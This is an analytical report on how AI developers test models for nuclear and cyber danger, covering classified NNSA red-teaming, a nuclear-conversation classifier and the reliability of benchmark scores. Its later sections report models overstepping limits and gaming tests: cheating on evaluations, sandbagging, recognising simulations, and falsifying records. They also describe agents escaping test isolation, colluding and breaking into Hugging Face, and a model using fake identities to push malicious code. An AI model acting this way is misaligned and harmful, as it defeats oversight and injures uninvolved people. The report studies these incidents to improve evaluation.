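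Anthropic's other rules still cover nuclear risk. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published two months before the rewrite, covers nuclear and radiological threats and includes tiers for evaluating models against the risks it lists. Anthropic's Usage Policy also bans the development of nuclear and radiological weapons, as ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development* records. The ban applies to users of every model, however capable, so it needs no threshold, but it doesn't determine whether Anthropic may release a model.

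The change removed less protection than it might seem, because a nuclear threshold that a company can't test by itself was never a very reliable condition for release. But Anthropic no longer has to explain in its Risk Reports whether a new model has crossed one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies set no nuclear threshold, but both companies now include nuclear risk in the documents they wrote for regulators, so legal requirements seem to be doing more than the companies' own policies to keep nuclear risk among the risks they cover.

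### A state programme that already has material

Suppose a government has nuclear material, laboratories and trained scientists, but its weapons programme is progressing slowly. The risk from a model then depends on how much it would add to what the scientists already know. The government has the material that attackers are usually assumed to be unable to get, and site security wouldn't stop it because it controls the guards.

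In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" in CBRN weapons. It removed that threshold when it rewrote its policy in 2026. The closest current threshold covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it lists weapons development as one example of a relevant field. But Anthropic currently tests for this threshold only in AI research, so a model could greatly speed up nuclear work without meeting it.

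OpenAI's tiers don't fit the case well either. The programme's scientists aren't novices, and they may want an old and well-understood kind of weapon.

The time a model saves a nuclear weapons programme would be a better measure than a novice's chance of success. A model that cut a programme from ten years to seven could change the balance of power in a region without changing the result of any novice test. But to estimate the time saved, a developer would have to know how far along the programme was and what was holding it up. The government running the programme hides those facts, and other governments that know some of them usually keep them secret too.

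Withholding a model would also do less to stop a state than to stop an ordinary user. A government can run an open-weight model on its own computers or try to steal a restricted one. Inspections, export controls and diplomacy are likely to matter more than any company's release decision. A developer could still refuse to help with recognisable weapons work, but much of what a weapons programme needs is ordinary engineering and physics that also applies to power reactors. Blocking all such help would stop much legitimate research.

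### A cyberattack on a nuclear site

A cyber threshold may already cover sabotage of nuclear facilities by computer. OpenAI's Critical level covers working exploits for unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems", and a nuclear power station is a critical system. OpenAI already blocks the general version of GPT-6 Astra from creating exploits for any target. Anthropic uses compromising critical public infrastructure as its example of misuse when it explains the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1.

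Experts at the Forum's workshops repeatedly stressed that the risks of nuclear hacking closely resemble the risks to other infrastructure, so a separate threshold would duplicate much of what developers already do. A model's score on cyber evaluations may also overstate its ability to attack a nuclear site. Operators keep critical control systems disconnected from outside networks, so a model that can break into a company over the internet may have no way to reach them.

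Most cyber thresholds describe how well a model can attack, regardless of how much harm a successful attack would cause. A small chance of a large radiation release could be worse than a high chance of stealing a company's files, so a model below the cyber threshold might still add an unacceptable risk at a nuclear site. Google DeepMind's threshold can account for this because it depends on expected harm. The others would need an additional rule for targets where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

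Cyber thresholds also measure little of the risk from plots that combine hacking with theft or an insider's help. If hacking is only a small part of the plan, a model could help with every part and still not reach the cyber threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber or nuclear threshold, though the company's safeguards might still block both kinds of attack.

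## How nuclear risk is tested and screened

In April 2024, specialists from the NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret government computing environment, where they could draw on classified knowledge without revealing it to the company. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in such an environment before. The specialists red-teamed the model by trying to make it give information that could help someone build a weapon. The pilot, which also included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the tests were continuing.

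Little of what the specialists learn leaves that environment. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive information. The company may therefore learn that a model did worse than the last one without learning which answers caused concern.

The public learns even less. The table compares what Anthropic has disclosed about the NNSA's tests with what it published in September 2026 about biological and chemical tests of Mythos 5.1.

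| | Nuclear tests by the NNSA | Biological and chemical tests of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Red-teaming in a classified environment | Red-teaming by experts and non-experts, automated tests, a team exercise |
| Tasks | Not disclosed | Described in outline |
| Scores | Not disclosed | For example, 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks |
| Score that counts as notable | Not disclosed | Above 0.80 on those two tasks |
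| Expert ratings of uplift | Not disclosed | On a scale from 0 to 4, with a median of 2 from the biologists |
| Conclusion | Not disclosed | The model may help with known weapons but can't replace the rare experts needed for new ones |

The biological and chemical results include disagreements. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero for uplift. This shows how much the finding depends on who judges. Nobody outside the arrangement would know if the NNSA's specialists disagreed just as widely.

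Most of this secrecy is hard to avoid, but publishing only the conclusion would reveal much less than publishing the tasks. The NNSA could state, for instance, whether any Claude model had given its specialists useful weapons information that isn't already public. Without at least that, outsiders can confirm that tests took place but can't use them as evidence that a model was safe to release.

### From red-teaming to a classifier

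After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a safeguard as well. They announced it in August 2025: a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox. They developed it in four steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that help to distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is unpublished, but the NNSA wrote it at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic to see it.
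2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the right answers. Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.

Testing the classifier with artificial prompts avoids exposing classified information or real users' conversations. The list of indicators was meant for a private company, so it couldn't include any indicator specific enough to reveal a secret. The classifier is therefore probably weakest on the most closely guarded subjects.

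In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

### How much "no false alarms" proves

A perfect record on harmless prompts means more if there were many of them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* put the total number of prompts, both concerning and harmless, at more than 300. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of each, but the percentages allow an estimate.

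Every error was a missed concerning prompt. These errors made up 3.8% of all labels and 5.2% of the labels on concerning prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been concerning. If the total was only slightly above 300, the figures fit 12 misses among about 231 concerning prompts, plus about 85 harmless prompts.

As with Astra's seven failures on the Elite challenges, zero observed cases still leave room for a higher true rate. With a large number of harmless prompts, *n*, the highest rate of false alarms, *p*, that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is roughly:

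*p ≈ 3/n*

With 85 harmless prompts, the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the test results is about 3.5%. Suppose users have a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 malicious ones (both figures are invented). The classifier would catch about 95 of the malicious conversations. At a 3.5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag 35,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 370 would be correct. The actual false-alarm rate may be far lower, but to show that it was below one in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

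The classifier has raised false alarms in live use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that they were harmless. False alarms are much less disruptive with this second step, because a flag leads to a closer look and needn't interrupt the user.

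Anthropic could also estimate the false-positive rate much better from live traffic than from the test. Almost every conversation is harmless, so it could divide the number of mistaken flags by the number of conversations screened. It could publish the result without revealing any of the NNSA's indicators. The rate of misses is much harder to measure this way, because someone would have to search the unflagged conversations for the few that should have been flagged.

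### What it could miss

The detection rate also has a margin of error. With about 231 concerning prompts, the Wilson formula used earlier for cyber ranges gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%.

A 94.8% detection rate may be good enough against someone who has to ask many questions. If each concerning conversation had an independent 94.8% chance of being flagged, at least one of five would almost certainly be flagged. Repeated attempts therefore make detection more likely, although they also give an attacker more chances to get past a model's refusals.

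This calculation assumes that the classifier screens everything, but in August 2025 Anthropic was running it on only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If it screened a random 10% of conversations (again an invented figure), the chance of flagging any one of them would fall to about 9.5%, and the chance of flagging at least one of five would be only 39%. Misses also aren't independent, because a person whose way of asking escapes the classifier once may well escape it every time.

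The test prompts were also easier than real ones. Anthropic says they were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that actual traffic proved "more complex and surprising". The company improved the classifier over several rounds of feedback, and if the published figures come from prompts already used to guide those improvements, they overstate how well it would do on new ones. A routine exercise came closer to a blind trial, because Anthropic's own red-teamers sent deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it caught them. Anthropic gave no numbers for this exercise, and testers who want to sound dangerous are probably easier to spot than a careful engineer who wants to avoid suspicion.

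At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's account of the classifier still used the figures from August 2025. Anthropic's models have changed greatly since then, and people now give them long tasks to do on their own. A weapons-related question in the middle of hours of ordinary engineering work may look very different from a short test prompt. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier performs today.

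These figures measure the classifier's performance, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The classifier should flag a request for weapons help whether the model would answer with a workable design or with nonsense, so Anthropic could attach it to a much weaker model and get a similar detection rate. In a release decision, the 94.8% figure is evidence about the safeguards, and only the NNSA's unpublished tests could show whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

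### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the project's best-known critic, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and has a background in nuclear safety. Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, reported her criticism for WIRED. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater", meaning protection that reassures people without making them safer. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her reasoning, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

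Anthropic replied that much of its safety work consists of building protections against risks before they arrive, and that the classifier is an example. It had similarly argued in its announcement that developers need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable.

Khlaaf is right that the absence of harm proves nothing about the classifier. If Claude has no useful weapons knowledge, no user could have extracted any, with or without screening. Her premise also weakens the NNSA's tests. When specialists question a model and get nothing useful, the model may lack the knowledge, or the specialists may have asked in the wrong way. If they asked in the wrong way, the indicators they drew up afterwards could have the same gaps as their questions.

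Her premise is too strong if it means that a model can never go beyond its training data. GPT-6 Astra found software flaws that nobody had published, and the nuclear security experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum worried that a model could draw new conclusions from scattered public facts. Hacking is the easier case because Astra could run an exploit and see whether it worked, but a model might still make useful inferences about weapons without such feedback.

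A classifier can also be useful when the model's answers are worthless, because asking a chatbot for help with a weapon reveals something about the person's intentions. Anthropic can close the account or look at what else that person has asked. Khlaaf's argument is therefore stronger against using the classifier to protect secrets than against using it to identify people who seek such help.

Khlaaf has herself described how a model could acquire the missing knowledge. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) examined proposals to use AI to prepare licence documents for nuclear plants. They argue that models trained on sensitive nuclear data would absorb some of it and that attackers might then extract it. They also object to OpenAI's partnership with US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security, because it would require giving OpenAI secrets as training material or as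 inputs. Training can leave secrets in a model that many other people use. Entering text need not change the model, but the security of that text depends on who controls the computers, so it matters that the NNSA ran its tests in a secure environment.

If developers did train a general model on such data, the premise behind Khlaaf's "moot" would be false. Keeping the data out of training would still protect better than a classifier, since a classifier misses some requests and a model can't reveal what it never learned.

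Anthropic's reply gives a fair reason to build a safeguard early, particularly one that places little burden on users. It doesn't show that any Claude model has posed a nuclear risk, and the same reasoning would justify a filter against almost any imagined danger. The one example in Anthropic's announcement of the filter catching something involved the company's own staff. The two sides disagree mainly about what Claude could tell a would-be weapon maker, and the NNSA is much better placed than either to know.

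### What other developers have published

OpenAI had experts question its o1 model and gave models multiple-choice questions on nuclear and radiological topics. It published the multiple-choice scores in system cards in early 2025. It acknowledged that it had no access to classified information and that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy, the NNSA's parent department.

A low score on a quiz about ordinary nuclear engineering supports the claim that a model is safe, because a model that can't answer such questions is unlikely to help with anything harder. A high score shows only that the model can answer questions many reactor engineers could answer, so these tests lost most of their value for release decisions as models improved.

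OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into its research category, so it no longer has to make a threshold finding on them. Its findings for GPT-6 Astra concerned other risks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon still group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the single label CBRN. A CBRN result from any of these three companies would count as evidence about nuclear weapons only if the company disclosed which nuclear questions it asked, or at least who asked them.

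Anthropic offered its approach to competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. A shared classifier would stop people from getting around a block by taking the same question to another company. But a way of asking that escaped one company's screening might escape them all. The classifier would also do nothing about open-weight models, since users can run them without it.

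### The government's role in 2026

Government testing requires a working relationship with the government, and Anthropic's broke down in February 2026. On 27 February, after a dispute over unrestricted military use of Claude, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*, 2026). A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

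The order could easily have covered the NNSA's tests, odd as it is to ban testing for dangerous knowledge as "use", because the agency has to run Claude to test it. If Anthropic's release rules had required an NNSA result, the government would have had a veto it could use for unrelated reasons, and a dispute over military contracts could have blocked every new model. The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect three days before the order, contained no nuclear threshold. Losing the tests would therefore not have stopped a release under that policy, but the company could have gone ahead with no expert check at all.

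By August, the government had a new voluntary programme for testing AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency (NSA) was taking a key role, although its deputy director didn't name the companies taking part. The NSA, which is separate from the NNSA, specialises in signals intelligence and computer security, so its involvement is more reassuring about cyber tests than about nuclear ones.

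In July, Anthropic was also hiring analysts to help stop its models from assisting with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026). They could review flagged conversations and write more realistic test prompts. They couldn't fully replace the NNSA's testers, because even analysts who had worked on nuclear weapons for the government would still have to keep its secrets.

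## Whether the scores measure real danger

Testers measure a model's cyber ability under artificial conditions, which can distort the score in either direction. A score is too low if real attackers would have more time, money or skill than the testers did. It is too high if the model remembered an answer, took a shortcut or attacked a network that nobody was defending. Developers can't assume these errors cancel out, because they rarely know how large each one is.

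### Small budgets and missing help

Limited computing budgets are a well-documented cause of low scores. In AISI's time-horizon tests, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and without the limit it always solved the sixth as well. AISI allows many more tokens on its cyber ranges, but thinks scores there would probably keep rising with a still larger budget, especially for recent models. Extra time on ExploitGym helped Mythos Preview much more than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Scores under tight limits therefore tend to understate a strong model's ability more than a weak one's, and can make a new model look closer to its predecessors than it is.

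Attackers can also make more attempts than testers. A model with a 2% chance of completing an attack would fail ten tests in a row about 82% of the time. AISI estimated that each attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85. At that price, an attacker could make 100 attempts for $8,500 and would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

One remedy is to report how the score changes with the budget. OpenAI does this for Astra on ExploitGym, with a limit on tokens but none on time. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the test hasn't reached the model's limit, but readers still don't know where that limit is. Matching a rich attacker's budget could delay a finished model's release by weeks.

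Human help is harder to include. OpenAI's experts gave Astra no help in its supervised attacks on real software, although OpenAI notes that in most research of this kind, a person directs the AI agent and steers it away from dead ends. Excluding that help makes sense for a threshold that describes a model working "without human intervention". But a skilled attacker working with Astra might need much less than the 29 hours Astra took alone to break into the first browser build.

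A test that keeps every agent isolated may miss part of the danger, because agents can help each other too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages. Together they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. A criminal group could set up such teamwork deliberately.

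Better tools and further training can raise a model's ability after the test. Developers can retest a model after each update or leave a safety margin below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. Neither method works well for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it and the original developer may never find out.

### Abilities that a model holds back

Testing a helpful-only model keeps refusals from lowering the score, but such a model may differ from the ordinary version in other ways. OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on several biology tests. On one test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. On another, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version scored 0.42. All four scores were well below OpenAI's thresholds, so the differences didn't matter. If only one version had exceeded a threshold, the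 cautious choice would have been to use the higher score.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is harder to deal with because the testers may not know it is happening. When instructed to, Astra could sandbag, and sometimes carry out forbidden tasks, without OpenAI's monitors reliably catching it. This doesn't show that Astra does either by its own choice, but it weakens any argument that a similar model is safe because it scored badly. High scores don't have this problem, since a model can't break into a browser without the skill to do it.

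Models can also recognise when they are being tested. This matters most for tests of conduct, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. AISI advises caution in interpreting its sabotage tests, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

Making tests more realistic, the usual remedy, doesn't always stop models from recognizing them. Anthropic tried to recreate an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic can't tell how often they would do the same on a real network.

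### Remembered answers

Contamination, the presence of a test's content or answers in training data, makes a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

Astra kept its large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's newer set of flaws and used far fewer tokens. Nobody had disclosed those flaws when Astra's training data ended. Astra also did much better than Sol on SRE-Bench, whose 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs. Memorization may explain part of Astra's perfect score, but it can't easily explain Astra's lead over Sol on all three tests.

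Memorised flaws can still be useful to an attacker, because many organisations are slow to install patches. But the attacker could often find the same flaw in a public database, so the model helps less than its score suggests. A memorised flaw shouldn't count at all towards a threshold that requires finding unknown ones.

Fresh tasks are the best remedy in use for memorization, but comparing scores on old and new tasks can be misleading. If a model scores 100% on the old flaws and 70% on the new ones, it may have memorized the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. To check, testers could run an older model whose training ended before either set was published. If its score fell from 50% to 35%, the same proportional drop, greater difficulty alone could explain the new model's result.

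New tasks also become less reliable over time, because once maintainers publish a flaw, it may end up in the next model's training data. Keeping the tasks private delays this, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair.

### Faulty scoring

Even with fresh tasks, a scoring error can give a model credit for something it didn't do. OpenAI found this problem in SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser flaws that a model has to discover. The public scoring program couldn't reliably determine whether a crash came from the intended flaw. OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks whether fixing the intended flaw would stop the crash.

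Small oversights can also reveal an answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to choose the working proteins from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some versions of Astra from earlier in training inferred that there was only one from the name of a setting on the test computer, which included "single_true". Astra still scored 0% on that test, but such a leak could easily have inflated a stronger model's score.

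The July tests at OpenAI had a more serious gap. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its internal version of ExploitGym checked only whether a model had the right secret, not whether it had exploited the intended flaw. Most of the agents involved in the incident had already obtained the secret by cheating, and the scoring program would have accepted it. OpenAI's later tests of Astra also used an AI judge to check the method.

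A judge can also be wrong, particularly if the record it reads is inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated from the incident, though only on a small scale. Testers therefore need a record that the model can't change as well as a judge that can interpret it.

### Networks without defenders

A real intruder may have to avoid guards, alarms and automatic defences, which AISI's early cyber ranges lacked. Irregular's results for Astra suggest how much these defences can matter. In Irregular's short exercises, Astra's average success rate was 100% both at finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but its success rate at evading detection was 52%.

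Suppose a model must avoid detection at three separate points in an attack and has a 52% chance of doing so at each. It would get past all three only 14% of the time. A test without defenders would not measure this obstacle. But an attacker with 100 similar targets could expect to go unnoticed at 14 of them, so poor evasion protects any one organisation better than it protects the whole group.

Tests with active defences, like those Irregular runs and AISI is building, are more informative, although each includes only the defences its designers thought of. A bank with a security team on duty all night is a harder target than a small company that leaves weekend alerts until Monday. Testers would need to run a model against several levels of defence to find out which organisations it could threaten.

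The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence from a defended company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's security systems detected the intrusion with the help of AI, but only after the agents had reached several internal networks over a weekend. The defenders limited the damage but did not prevent the break-in. Because around 700 agents took part, the attack doesn't show what a single agent could have done.

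### How often models break the rules

Hacking exercises have rules about which systems a model may attack and which methods it may use. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models broke these rules. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to a goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI didn't prompt any of the models to cheat.

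AISI used another AI model to review each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. Researchers refined this monitor over several rounds to reduce false alarms and compared its findings with cases that people had identified. It could still miss some cheating, so the rates in the table are minimums. The rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The approximate counts apply those rates to the 475 runs per model reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

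| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

All five models cheated in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or looked for answers in the testing software. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, and AISI thinks that how developers train a model has a large effect.

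AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible. The model working on it tried to reach AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

The table counts attempts to cheat, not undeserved successes. AISI manually reviews the records behind its published capability results and, as far as it knows, none of those results includes a success from undetected cheating. Reviewing all 2,375 runs in the study would take one person almost 30 working weeks at half an hour each.

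Quicker checks are less reliable. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning didn't always reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Opus 4.7 recorded no reasoning for the action in 87%. AISI therefore combines automated monitoring with manual review, but it worries that faster releases will leave outside testers too little time. It says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

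### Whether cheating makes a score worthless

Suppose a model retrieves the secret in 60 of 100 runs, but cheats in 12 of those 60. Its score is 60% if testers count every success, 48% if they count the cheating runs as failures, and about 55% (48 of 88) if they leave those runs out. Counting the cheating runs as failures could underestimate the model, because it might have succeeded in some of them without cheating if the shortcut hadn't been available.

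The kind of cheating matters more than the choice of formula. A model that copies a solution from a website has shown that it can search the web. If it breaks into the testers' own systems to get the answer, it has shown the kind of ability the test was meant to measure, possibly against a harder target. Testers should leave both cases out of the benchmark score so that models remain comparable. But a developer deciding on a release should treat the break-in as evidence that the model has dangerous abilities and may exceed its permissions.

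The agents that attacked Hugging Face were stuck on their assigned tasks, so an honest benchmark score would have given them no credit, even though they had found and exploited unknown flaws in real systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks and expert assessments already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded that abilities measured in tests also apply in the real world. This is good evidence that high cyber scores can warn of real danger, but one incident can't show at what score a model becomes dangerous.

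### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in happened while OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters, as testers normally do. The test computers had no direct internet access, but the agents found a flaw in a supporting system and got online.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, thinks that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand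 long records, so their explanation of the break-in is uncertain.

The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and several of its credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It rebuilt some of its computers, replaced credentials, and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents also used accounts on four other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

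OpenAI's staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious it was. An OpenAI security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI has since put stricter barriers between its test computers and the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in every test that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against a different kind of attack.

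### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 forbidden actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

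In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says some attempts came close to succeeding. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, three days after the behaviour began.

AISI identified several mistakes in its test design. Some runs wrongly indicated to the agent that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online, and the test had no live monitoring. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, checking that tasks have a permitted solution, and requiring a specific reason for any internet access.

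Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. In four cases, Claude models were told during an outside partner's tests that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

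These cases also show how transcript review can fail. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It found the fourth only in August, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, and automated filters selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. This search found all four incidents again and no others of similar severity. People could not review that many records by hand, so Anthropic had to rely on one AI system to find misconduct by others.

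### Realistic tests and safe tests

Testers want to know what a model could do for a capable attacker, who would have internet access and might get past the model's safeguards. Testing the model under the same conditions is more realistic but also makes an accident more likely. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

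As a precaution, the current version of ExploitGym keeps the model offline throughout and doesn't let it install extra software, which also prevents it from looking up answers. But the model can't consult documentation or download useful tools, so its score may be too low. Testers can install common tools beforehand, though they can't predict everything an attacker would use.

Offline tests can fail as well, because the barriers have to withstand the abilities that testers want to measure. OpenAI had described its ExploitGym environment as "highly isolated". Before testing a new model, a developer doesn't know how well it can break through such barriers, so security designed for the previous model may be too weak. The cautious approach is to start with strict isolation and add realism only after seeing the first results.

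Restoring the normal safeguards would reduce the danger more directly. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the testing infrastructure. But stricter instructions may also lead the model to avoid legitimate parts of the exercise. A developer could test underlying ability on isolated computers, then test the safeguarded product under more realistic conditions. The developer would still have little direct evidence of what an attacker with internet access could do after removing the safeguards.

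Impossible tasks pose a similar problem. Removing them would give agents one less reason to look for forbidden solutions, but they can be hard to distinguish from very difficult tasks. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely. If a model gives up too readily, though, its score will understate its ability, as happened when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly dismissed some ExploitGym flaws as impossible to exploit. Persistence makes a model better at difficult attacks, but also more likely to keep going when it should stop.

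Live monitoring and careful checks of the setup involve less of a compromise, since neither has to limit what the model can do within the exercise. They take money and time, and monitors can miss things, but AISI and Anthropic could probably have used them to prevent much of the harmful activity. After AISI's incident, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet set conditions before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These conditions should make accidents less likely, but small testing groups may struggle to afford the necessary security.

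## Who checks the developer's judgement

OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, ran most of the tests of GPT-6 Astra, decided what the results meant, judged its own safeguards good enough, and then sold access to the model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind work in much the same way. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. Many of the decisions, such as whether success against a few targets counts as "many", depend on judgement, and a company with a finished model has a reason to settle each doubt in favour of release.

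Developers reply that nobody else could evaluate their models as well. They know how they trained the model, can run it without safeguards, and can pay for the computing. An outside tester without these advantages will probably record lower scores for the model, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Developers can also point to models they have delayed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy didn't require it to, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

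Expertise is a good reason for developers to run the tests, but it doesn't follow that they should make the final judgement on the results. Delaying a release costs a company money, so the delays show that profit doesn't determine every decision. Outsiders still can't tell how many decisions it does determine, because they hear about the models a company holds back but have no list of the releases that a neutral judge would have stopped.

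Outside testers help most when they work independently. Suppose the developer's team and an outside team each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the outside team borrows the developer's tasks, tools and advice, it will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that both miss it could stay close to 20%.

### Four degrees of outside checking

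| Kind of check | What the checker can find out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a report | Whether the developer's conclusion follows from its published results | The developer chooses what to publish |
| Testing the public model | What users can get from the finished product | Safeguards hide some of the model's ability, and people are already using it |
| Testing before release with safeguards off | What the model can do, while the developer can still change its plans | The developer usually decides who gets access and for how long |
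| Power to stop a release | Whatever the law lets the authority demand | The authority needs a clear standard for using its power |

UK AISI tests models before release and publishes many of its findings itself. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and it has tested Astra with the cyber safeguards off. But it has no legal power to demand a model or block a release.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI can't stop a release, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced two models off the market in June.

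Irregular, the security company that tested Astra, has deeper access to models than ordinary customers do, but it relies on developers for that access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI did publish Irregular's results on Astra, even though they complicated OpenAI's own finding about hardened targets.

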